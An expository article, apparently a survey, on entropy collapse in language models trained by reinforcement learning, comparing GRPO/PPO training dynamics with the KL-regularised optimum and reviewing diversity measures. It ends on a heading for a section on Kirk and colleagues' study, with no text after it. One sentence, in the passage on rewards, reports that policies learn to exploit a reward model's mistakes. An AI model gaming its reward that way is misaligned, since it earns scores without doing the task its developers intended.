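# Entropy collapse in language models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with the KL-regularised optimum

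## The objective, its optimum and the meaning of entropy

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to adjust a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. In most analyses, the objective is the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the model that training started from. Entropy measures how widely the trained model spreads its probability over possible outputs, and entropy collapse is a rapid fall in entropy towards zero during training.

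The two-term objective has an exact solution, which gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on networks that check individual reasoning steps, proves this and infers that the generator it trains "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". However, *DAPO* (2025), which documents an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes early runs in which entropy fell quickly and the responses to some prompts were "nearly identical".

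The theorem and the ByteDance observation do not strictly contradict each other. The theorem describes the solution of an optimisation problem, while the observation is of a network partway through training. A response can also have non-zero probability without ever appearing in a sample. But anyone who trains or evaluates a model needs to know which of these differences explains what they observe.

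### Policies and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and the process repeats until an end marker appears. The probability of the whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A language model is therefore a probability distribution over token sequences, which is how Korbak (2024) defines it in *Aligning language models with human preferences*. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy.

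The reward R(x, y) is usually one number for the whole response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Its output is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. *SAGE* (2026) uses 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. DAPO uses 1 and −1, and its developers preferred a rule to a reward model because policies learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. For entropy, the important difference between the two kinds of reward is how often responses tie. A reward model's graded scores seldom tie exactly, whereas a verifier sorts all possible responses into two classes, so all correct responses tie.

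### One training step

The algorithms proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) dominate this literature. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a simplified descendant of PPO and is easier to follow.

A GRPO step begins by storing a copy of the current policy, π_old, and drawing a group of G responses from it for each prompt. DeepSeekMath drew 64 per question, and DAPO drew 16 for each of 512 prompts. These groups are large by earlier standards, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes to GRPO judging a response only against the others in its group.

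That judgement is the advantage, the response's reward relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Suppose 2 of 8 responses are correct and the reward is 1 or 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Rewards of 1 and −1 would give the same advantages. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, including tokens that did not affect the outcome. If all 8 responses are correct, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes no reward gradient.

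PPO instead estimates advantages using a value model, typically about as large as the policy, that is trained to predict the remaining reward at each token. DeepSeekMath dropped the value model to save memory, and because it is hard to train one to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

Next comes the probability ratio. For each sampled token, with c standing for the prompt and the tokens before it,

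ρ = π_θ(token | c) / π_old(token | c)

where π_θ is the policy under update. Both algorithms then maximise the average over tokens of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip(·) forces the ratio into the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is commonly 0.2. Take a token with positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, after which the expression is flat and the gradient vanishes. With a negative advantage, the flat part starts once the ratio has dropped to 0.8. The minimum matters when a token has moved the wrong way: a favoured token whose ratio has fallen to 0.5 still gets its full gradient. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the original PPO paper, describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective.

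The limit is relative, so it restricts unlikely tokens far more than likely ones. DAPO points out that with ε at 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops, while a token at 0.9 has a nominal limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses, but it bounds neither the ratio nor the KL divergence, and updates made for other tokens can carry a probability past the limit.

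Finally, the optimiser takes one or more gradient steps on the batch, discards it, and samples again. The number of steps determines whether clipping can contribute to a loss of entropy. At the start of an update, π_θ equals π_old and every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect on the first step. DeepSeekMath took only one step per batch, so its clip never acted. DAPO takes 16, and most of them use ratios that have moved away from 1.

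PPO and GRPO apply the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model at different points. PPO, as used in RLHF, subtracts β log(π_θ/π_ref) from the reward at every token. GRPO instead adds an estimate of the divergence directly to the loss. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that PPO's version may discourage long responses because the penalty accumulates over their tokens. Both versions compare the policy with a model that may be thousands of steps old, whereas clipping compares it with its own state a few gradient steps earlier.

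### The regularised objective and its exact solution

Fix a prompt and drop x from the notation. The objective is

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref), with y drawn from π

where KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own responses, of how much more probable the policy makes them than the reference model does. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward a given departure has to earn.

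The penalty already contains an entropy term. Expanding the logarithm gives −KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y), where H is the entropy of the distribution over responses. The first term rewards higher entropy, and the second rewards responses to which the reference model assigns high probability, so increasing one term can decrease the other.

A few lines are enough to solve the problem. Define

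π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)

where Z only makes the probabilities sum to one, and is finite whenever the reward has an upper bound. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this into J. The π_ref terms cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique maximiser. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states this identity. The more common proof, which uses a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, gives the same formula.

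An exponential is never zero, so π*(y) is positive wherever π_ref(y) is positive. A language model computes token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a positive probability, so both π_ref and π* have full support in practice, covering even gibberish. As β grows, π* approaches the reference model, and as β shrinks, it concentrates on the highest-reward responses. When β is small, π* can be so concentrated that sampling would only ever produce a small fraction of its support.

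The identity also gives the loss in the objective when a policy misses the optimum. If a policy keeps π*'s relative odds within some set of responses and gives all other responses zero probability, its divergence from π* is minus the logarithm of the probability π* assigns to that set. Dropping responses that hold half of π*'s probability therefore lowers the objective by β log 2, which is 0.028 units of reward at DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04. Dropping 99% lowers it by 0.18. A run can thus be within a few hundredths of the best attainable value even though it no longer produces responses that make up half of the optimum's probability.

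### Where the formula came from, and what it assumes

The objective was in use for sequence generation by 2017, but there was little agreement on why it should include the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) offered a reason in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They first considered the objective without the penalty. The policy that maximises expected reward then puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, or on the set of responses that tie for highest. They called this distribution collapse and argued that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward function.

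With the penalty added, training becomes variational inference, which means fitting a tractable distribution to a posterior by minimising a KL divergence, here KL(π‖π*). The reference model acts as the prior, exp(R/β) as the evidence, and π* as the Bayesian posterior. Korbak and colleagues (2022) used this to explain why models trained with the penalty keep the fluency and diversity of the original. The mathematics is sound, but the explanation goes too far, because a posterior can itself be narrow. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole argument on this possibility. Korbak and colleagues also conceded that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing hyperparameters, which include β.

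Anyone who uses π* to predict what a trained model will do takes on three assumptions.

One assumption is that the network can represent π*. The formula comes from optimising over all distributions on strings, but Korbak and colleagues noted that a given architecture may not be able to express the posterior. They valued the Bayesian view partly because it separates the choice of a target distribution from the problem of approximating it.

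Another assumption is that optimisation reaches the KL-regularised optimum, π*. It usually doesn't, or at least nobody checks. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, observe that practitioners rarely train to convergence. They still consider π* a reasonable model because a policy that starts at the reference model and stops early will not have moved far. That supports the claim that the policy is near π_ref, but it doesn't show that the policy is near π*. There is some reason to doubt that it is, since a policy can drop probability mass with only a small KL penalty. The algorithm also learns only from sampled responses, so a correct solution that never appears in a group gets no direct reinforcement, whatever probability π* assigns to it.

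The formula also requires β to be above zero, but much current work sets it to zero. DAPO removes the KL term because a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, also omits it, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes GRPO with β ≥ 0, which treats zero as an ordinary setting. Without the KL term, R/β is undefined, the full-support theorem does not apply, and the objective becomes the pure reward maximisation that Korbak and colleagues warned about. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that the pressure to collapse always comes from the expected-return term, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it.

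That conclusion needs some care when rewards are verifiable. If a thousand responses are all correct, a policy that spreads its probability over them earns the same expected reward as one that always repeats a single response. The unpenalised objective therefore rules out wrong responses but does not favour more or less variety among correct ones. If a run ends with only one correct response, the objective did not require it, so the cause must be the sampling or the update rule.

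Even when β is above zero, the coefficient in a GRPO configuration file differs from the β in the formula, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the reward differently for each prompt. In the example with 2 correct responses out of 8, the standard deviation is 0.43, so a configured value of 0.04 acts roughly like a β of 0.017 with the raw reward.

### Token entropy and sequence entropy

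Training dashboards plot token entropy. At position t, with cₜ standing for the prompt and the tokens so far, the entropy of the next-token distribution is

Hₜ = −Σ π(v | cₜ) log π(v | cₜ), summed over all tokens v in the vocabulary

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. A choice with only one possible outcome has an entropy of 0 nats, a fair coin flip 0.69, and a uniform choice among 50,000 tokens 10.8. The reported figure is the average of Hₜ over positions in the policy's own responses.

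Sequence entropy applies the same definition to whole responses: H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), summed over all y. Nobody can enumerate that sum, but nobody has to. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and taking expectations position by position gives

H(π) = E[ H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T ], with y drawn from π and T its length

So the sequence entropy is the expected sum of the token entropies along a response. One can estimate it as mean token entropy times mean response length, provided the token entropies are averaged over all tokens pooled across responses. Averaging within each response first and then across responses gives short responses too much weight.

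Suppose a policy's mean token entropy has fallen to 0.05 nats, which looks like zero on most plots. If its responses are 2,000 tokens long, its sequence entropy is 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 nats, the same as that of a uniform distribution over e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, different responses. A policy would have about this entropy if it were certain at 1,856 positions and chose between two equally likely tokens at each of the other 144. Two samples from such a policy would almost never match word for word.

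Low token entropy alone does not mean that a policy produces only one response. For the policy above to produce roughly one response, its sequence entropy would have to fall to about 1 nat, which over 2,000 tokens is a mean token entropy of 0.0005 nats. Over ten tokens, the same 0.05 nats per token gives a sequence entropy of only 0.5 nats, so one answer can easily dominate. Token entropy is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without the response length.

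Decoding settings can also make the sampler narrower than the policy π, which has full support. DAPO's evaluations, for example, use top-p sampling at 0.7, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 70% of the probability. If a single token has more than 70%, it is always chosen.

### Entropy, diversity and pass@k

The 10⁴³ responses in the example may all be the same proof with different connecting words. Entropy counts every distinction between strings equally, whether the difference is a new method or a new synonym. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show that token entropy can fail to track useful variety in experiments that compare GRPO with self-distillation, where the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has a correct response in its prompt. In a graph path-finding task, adding an explicit diversity reward to GRPO produced visibly more varied routes, but token entropy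 was similar with and without the reward. On science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than GRPO but solved fewer questions when given 16 samples for each (78.7% against 83.6% with the Qwen3-8B model).

Those last figures are values of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p on each independent try,

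pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a benchmark reports the average over prompts. To estimate it from n samples of which c are correct, with n at least k, one computes the share of all k-sized subsets that contain a correct response, 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C counts combinations. This uses every sample, and is much less noisy than drawing k responses once and looking.

Pass@k can distinguish between policies that have the same pass@1. Suppose one policy solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 16, the first policy reaches almost 100%, while the second stays at 50% because more samples never solve the second problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it a central paradox of RLVR that pass@k often falls while pass@1 rises.

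Pass@k measures only whether any final answer was right, so a policy with one reliable method scores as well as a policy with five. Guessing also scores well when there are few possible answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing has a pass@16 of 99%. The science questions in the self-distillation comparison were multiple choice, so some of GRPO's advantage at 16 samples could come simply from more scattered answers.

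## Working out how much diversity the optimum keeps

Finding out how much variety the regularised optimum keeps does not require training a model. The calculation uses the reference model's probabilities, the rewards and β. The normalising constant Z is out of reach for a real language model, but dividing one response's probability by another's cancels it:

log π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = log π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

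GX-Chen and colleagues base their analysis in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the optimum. The log of this ratio equals the log of the same ratio under the reference model plus the difference in the responses' rewards divided by β.

As an example, suppose a prompt has only four possible answers. The reference model gives two wrong answers probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, and gives two right answers, "the common answer" and "the rare answer", probabilities of 0.27 and 0.03. Its entropy is 1.19 nats, and its pass rate p is 0.30.

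### When all right answers earn the same reward

With rewards of 0 and 1, the right answers tie, so the reward term vanishes from the ratio between them. The common answer stays nine times as likely as the rare one at every value of β. Only the split between right and wrong changes:

| β | Accuracy | Common answer | Rare answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.19 |
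| 1 | 54% | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

At β = 0.1 the optimum has lost almost three quarters of the reference model's entropy. The whole loss comes from removing wrong answers, and the relative probabilities of the right answers are unchanged. A steep fall in entropy can therefore be what the objective requires. Entropy can also rise. If the reference model gave one wrong answer a probability of 0.90 and two right answers 0.05 each, entropy would rise from 0.39 to 0.69 nats at the optimum.

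Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives the relation between β and the optimum's accuracy μ:

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p)/p)

The optimum reaches 90% accuracy at β = 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and at β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. The coefficients people use are usually much smaller, which makes the optimum almost perfectly accurate. At β = 0.04, even on a prompt that the reference model solves once in a million tries, only about one in 72,000 responses would be wrong at the optimum. Real runs are far less accurate than this on hard prompts, which is a sign that they have not reached π*.

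We can't list every possible answer to a real prompt, but we can estimate the optimum's diversity from samples of the reference model. With 0/1 rewards and a small β, the optimum is in effect the reference model restricted to its correct responses. We can predict its mix of methods by drawing a few hundred responses from the reference model with no temperature or top-p adjustment, discarding the wrong ones, and counting how many use each method. We can predict its sequence entropy by averaging −log π_ref(y) over the correct responses and subtracting log(1/p). In the example, the average is 1.53 nats and log(1/p) is 1.20, so the predicted entropy is 0.33 nats.

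GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that when right answers earn equal rewards, KL-regularised training never raises the probability of a rare one relative to a common one. This follows from the formula. Their broader claim that the objective itself induces collapse needs qualifying in this case, because the optimum keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among right answers. If the reference model gives those answers equal probability, the optimum does too.

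One experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several KL coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary KL-regularised runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. Because both answers earned the same reward, the optimum would have kept the starting model's odds. The runs that settled on 1 therefore ended up much less diverse than the optimum, unless the starting model almost never wrote 2, and any run that settled on 2 ended up favouring the number that is less likely under the optimum. The experiment is good evidence that training collapses the model's outputs, but rather weak evidence that the optimum itself is collapsed.

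### When rewards differ

When a reward model gives graded scores, the diversity of the optimum depends heavily on β. If two responses have the same reference probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one is e^(0.1/β) times as likely at the optimum. That is 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1, and about 10⁴³ times as likely at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value. A gap of 0.1 may well be noise in the reward model, in which case the optimum at that β concentrates on whichever response scored higher by chance.

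When the reference probabilities differ as well, the two terms can pull in opposite directions. They cancel at

β = (R(y₂) − R(y₁)) / (log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂))

Above this value of β, the optimum favours the response that the reference model already preferred, and below it, the optimum favours the response with the higher reward. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a small token space with two good regions. One had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives a switch at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the preferred region did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

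In the four-answer example, suppose the rare right answer gets a reward of 1.0 and the common one only 0.9, perhaps because a reward model scores the rare answer's style higher. The switch, where the two are equally likely, is then at β = 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046. As β falls, the entropy of the optimum rises from 0.50 nats at β = 0.15 to 0.69 at the switch, then drops to practically zero at β = 0.001, where the rare answer has almost all the probability. A sweep over coefficients can therefore show entropy increasing over part of the range as the penalty gets weaker.

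The sampling procedure also works for graded rewards if each reference sample gets a weight proportional to exp(R/β), but the estimate becomes unreliable when β is small. At β = 0.001, a sample whose reward is 0.1 higher than the next best receives essentially all the weight, so the estimate depends on a single sample. Checking the largest weight before relying on the estimate can reveal this problem.

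Verifiable rewards can also produce reward gaps between strategies, as opposed to individual responses. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) assumes each strategy has a fixed reward and applies the penalty to the distribution over strategies. It proves that once the gap between the best and second-best strategy is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best one. This holds whether the penalty is the KL divergence or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL.

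The response-level formula gives a very different answer. Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, and they succeed 90% and 80% of the time. If each strategy's reward is fixed at its success rate and β = 0.001, the optimum again favours the better strategy by about 10⁴³ to 1. The response-level formula gives odds of only 9 to 8, because the optimum can drop the failed attempts at each strategy and keep the successful ones. This result is closer to practice when training can remove a strategy's failures. If the model cannot learn to execute the weaker strategy more reliably, it can gain reward only by abandoning that strategy, and the strategy-level result is the better guide.

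### Reversing the direction of the penalty

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is called the reverse KL and averages over the policy's responses. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's responses, so it becomes large when the policy gives very low probability to responses the reference model often produces. In ordinary distribution fitting, the forward KL has a reputation for covering every mode, so some researchers use it as the penalty.

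GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under this penalty belongs to a different family:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards have equal denominators, so the reference odds between right answers survive here too. In the four-answer example with β = 0.1, Λ comes to about 1.03. The common answer gets 0.84 and the rare one 0.09, still nine to one. Accuracy is 93%, against 99.99% under the reverse KL, and entropy is 0.60 nats instead of 0.33. All of the extra entropy is on wrong answers.

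The direction of the KL term matters more when rewards differ. Suppose two responses each have probability 0.5 in the reference model, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and β = 0.001. The forward-KL formula gives odds of about 200 to 1 in favour of the better response, compared with about 10⁴³ to 1 for reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that coverage depends mainly on β and on the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, and much less on the type of KL. That is right for tied rewards, but when rewards differ and β is small, the type of KL determines whether the weaker response appears about once in 200 samples or almost never.

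They also prove that, when rewards vary, following the gradient of this objective is not the same as minimising a forward KL to any fixed target. Forward KL's reputation for covering modes comes from minimising it to a fixed target, so mode coverage is not guaranteed under this objective.

### What a collapse costs

By the identity J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), a policy that misses the optimum loses

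J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*)

A policy that always gives the common answer has a divergence from π* of −log 0.90, or 0.105 nats, so complete collapse lowers the objective by 0.105β. That is about 0.01 at β = 0.1 and about 0.0001 at β = 0.001, the latter equivalent to losing a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. In a batch of 8,192 responses, the size DAPO used, the mean reward has a standard error of about 0.0055 when half the responses are correct, even if they are all treated as independent. This is about fifty times the loss from complete collapse at β = 0.001. The objective still has a definite optimum at that β, but the penalty does almost nothing to keep a policy there.

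Collapse onto the rare answer lowers the regularised objective more, by 2.3β, because π* gives that answer a probability of only 0.10. For long responses, suppose π* has 100 nats of sequence entropy. A policy that repeats one typical response word for word then falls about 100β below the optimum, or 0.1 at β = 0.001, which is a serious loss. A policy that keeps only one method, with a 90% share under π*, and all the variation in wording within it falls only 0.105β below. A small β can therefore discourage verbatim repetition while barely discouraging the loss of methods.

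All of this assumes that a network can represent π*. If it can't, a fully collapsed policy may score best on the penalised objective. Suppose the best varied policy the network can represent is right 95% of the time, with nine-to-one odds between the right answers and the original odds between the wrong ones. The collapsed policy gives the common right answer every time. The varied policy gets 0.05 less reward but is 0.346 nats closer to the reference model, so the collapsed policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.144.

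Dymetman worked through one such case in full. The outputs are the 27 possible strings of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a string is valid if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token cannot depend directly on the first. It can still produce valid strings reliably by repeating one token. At β = 0.2, the best policy Dymetman found by gradient ascent had 97% of its probability on the three constant strings. At β = 0.1, the best policy found had 97% on a single string and an entropy of 0.22 nats, compared with about 2.0 nats for the reference model restricted to valid strings.

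The same family included policies much closer to that restricted model, but they were valid less often, and validity matters most when β is small. The example is deliberately extreme, since a transformer, unlike these policies, can look back at every earlier token. Dymetman offers the mechanism as a qualitative prediction for real models, not a formal guarantee.

### Letting β approach zero, and setting it to zero

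As β shrinks towards zero with 0/1 rewards, π* converges to the reference model conditioned on the answer being correct, written π_c. In the four-answer example, π_c puts 0.90 on the common answer and 0.10 on the rare one. Dymetman calls π_c the filtered model and shows that it is the closest distribution to the reference model among those that always give correct answers.

Setting β to exactly zero gives no such result, because all policies that are always correct then score equally, as Lochab, Li and Zhang prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026).

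Letting β approach 0 gives a different result from setting it to 0. For any positive β, π_c scores higher on the objective than the fully collapsed policy, by an amount that approaches 0.105β as β shrinks. At β = 0, the objective does not distinguish between them. There is therefore no predicted mix of right answers for a run with β = 0, and the mix it ends with depends on how the policy drifts during training. In practice, a run at β = 0.001 may behave similarly, because missing its target lowers the objective so little.

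If a single response has the highest reward, the KL-regularised optimum becomes a point mass on that response as β goes to zero, which is also the optimum under pure reward maximisation. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) derives this limit for image generators trained by reinforcement learning. Much of the confusion about whether weak regularisation "causes" collapse comes from applying this result to verifiable rewards, where multiple responses usually tie for the highest reward.

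### Comparing a trained model with the prediction

Conditioning on correctness also gives a test for a trained model. On right answers, π_ref(y) equals p times π_c(y). Substituting this into the divergence of any always-correct policy gives

KL(π‖π_ref) = log(1/p) + KL(π‖π_c)

The first term is the unavoidable cost of being right every time. The rest is the policy's divergence from the reference model conditioned on correctness. For the four-answer example, where log(1/p) is 1.20 nats:

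| Always-correct policy | KL from reference | Excess over log(1/p) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the nine-to-one odds | 1.20 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Always the common answer | 1.31 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Even split | 1.71 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Always the rare answer | 3.51 | 2.30 | 0 |

An excess shows that the policy has redistributed probability among the right answers, but not whether its entropy is now above or below the optimum's. Splitting probability evenly between the answers produces almost five times the excess of collapsing onto the common one, yet leaves more entropy than the optimum. Telling the two cases apart requires a second measurement, either sequence entropy or a count of distinct methods.

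No real model is right every time. At accuracy μ the smallest possible divergence, which Dymetman also derives, is

μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p))

For 90% accuracy in the example, this is 0.79 nats. Any excess can now come from changes among the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

The comparison can go wrong in several ways. The formula uses the KL of whole responses, whereas training logs often report an average per token, and 0.001 nats per token over 2,000 tokens is 2 nats. The floor, log(1/p), has to be calculated from each prompt's pass rate p and then averaged, because calculating it from the average pass rate gives too low a figure. If the reference model never solves a prompt in the available samples, the samples give only a lower bound on log(1/p). In long responses, a change of wording or layout can add many nats above the floor without eliminating any solution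 method.

A more direct check for lost answers is to score correct responses sampled from the reference model. With 0/1 rewards, no correct response is less probable at the optimum than in the reference model, and for small β each one's probability is multiplied by 1/p, where p is the reference model's probability of answering correctly. In the example, the rare answer rises from 0.03 to 0.10. For each sampled response, one can compute log π(y) − log π_ref(y) and compare it with log(1/p), which is +1.20 here. A negative value means that training has made a correct response less probable, so the model is not at the optimum. This check quickly detects collapse onto the common answer, because the rare answer's score falls without limit while the KL excess is only 0.11.

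### What full support guarantees

The full-support theorem in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* guarantees only that every probability is above zero, which doesn't justify its corollary, titled "Avoidance of Mode Collapse". At β = 0.01 in the four-answer example, the more common wrong answer has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so it is in the support but will never be sampled in practice. In the version with graded rewards and β = 0.001, the common right answer also has a negligible probability, and the distribution gives one answer practically every time despite having full support.

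The paper itself notes that the optimum concentrates near the highest-reward actions as its coefficient approaches zero. Its generator also has an entropy bonus, which changes the calculation slightly. With a bonus of weight η added to the KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β + η)) · exp(R(y)/(β + η))

The exponent on π_ref flattens the reference odds. With β and η both at 0.05, the nine-to-one odds between the right answers become three to one. This increases variety, which the KL penalty alone cannot do at any β when rewards are equal. Even with the entropy bonus, however, the probabilities still depend exponentially on reward.

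Both coefficients in the adversarial training paper are 0.01, so β + η is 0.02. The generator earns a reward for writing a faulty reasoning step that the reward model accepts. Consider the case where the coefficients apply to whole steps, as in the theorem, and two faulty steps have equal reference probability. If the reward model accepts one 60% of the time and the other 50%, the optimum makes the first e^(0.1/0.02) = e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the second.

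Lochab and colleagues make a similar slip in the opposite direction for the case without a KL penalty. They state that for any sufficiently small entropy bonus, the exact optimum is uniform over the right answers and zero on the wrong ones. With β = 0, the formula above gives each wrong answer odds of e^(−1/η) against each right one, so the statement holds only in the limit as η goes to 0. The error is harmless for a handful of answers, but it matters more for text, where wrong strings vastly outnumber right ones and their tiny individual odds can add up to a large share of the probability.

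The theorem does imply a lower bound on each response's probability at the optimum. If rewards span a range ΔR, no response's probability falls by more than a factor of e^(ΔR/β) between the reference model and the optimum. For rewards of 0 and 1, limiting that factor to ten requires a β of at least 0.43. At β = 0.01, the bound allows a reduction by a factor of about 10⁴³.

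## Measuring diversity loss in models trained on human preferences

When a program can mark the reference model's samples right or wrong, those marks give a quick estimate of how much diversity the optimum keeps. No program can mark a short story or a summary this way, so for chat models researchers draw several responses to the same prompt and measure how much they differ. A trained model can look more varied than its starting point on one measure of diversity and far less varied on another.

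A chat model usually starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example responses. Preference training follows, using either RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO fits the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Both methods target the same KL-regularised optimum.

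### Choosing a measure

Measures that count word sequences require the least computation. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). EAD pools the responses to a prompt, counts the different sequences of one to five tokens, and divides by the count expected from a uniform random draw. Sixteen identical short responses score about 1/16, and sixteen with almost no wording in common score close to 1.

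Paraphrasing can raise EAD without adding new ideas. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras studied Olmo 3, an open 7B model family whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. On story prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the fully trained reasoning version, yet the stories became much more alike in content. Repetition within a single response also lowers EAD, which may partly explain the base model's low score.

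Embedding similarity is better at detecting this kind of loss. A sentence encoder turns each response into a vector, and the score is the average cosine distance between pairs. On the same story prompts, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. But two responses on the same subject can have similar vectors while disagreeing about it, so both research groups also used a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which predicts whether one text entails or contradicts another, and counted contradictions as diversity. A high NLI score is hard to interpret, however. On questions about contested values, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 still gave contradictory answers across samples, and Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these answers expressed several viewpoints or were just incoherent.

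Semantic clustering groups responses that mean the same thing and counts the groups. This count is the easiest result to explain, but it depends on how similar two responses must be for the clustering method to treat them as the same, and 16 samples can yield at most 16 clusters. The Vendi score avoids a hard cut-off by computing an effective number of distinct responses from all pairwise similarities. It is 1 when all responses are identical and 16 when 16 responses have nothing in common. Errors in the encoder used to compute the similarities also affect the score.

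The measures above all compare finished texts. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, instead measure the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is the exponential of the average token entropy, so an entropy of 0.69 nats gives a branching factor of 2. Like token entropy, it means little without the response length, and it can't distinguish a choice of plot from a choice of synonym. Yang and colleagues average within each response before averaging across responses, which gives short responses extra weight. They also use top-p sampling at 0.9, so any position where one token has more than 90% of the probability counts as having no alternatives.

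Any measure of diversity depends on which responses are compared. Per-input diversity compares responses to the same prompt, and across-input diversity compares one response from each of many prompts. A model with one fixed answer per question has no per-input diversity but can have plenty across inputs. A model that answers every prompt in the same tone and structure loses some of both. For open-ended text, a reasonable minimum is to measure embedding distance or count clusters among the responses to each prompt, and to report EAD alongside to show whether the remaining variation is only in the wording.

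### Kirk and colleagues' study of RLHF

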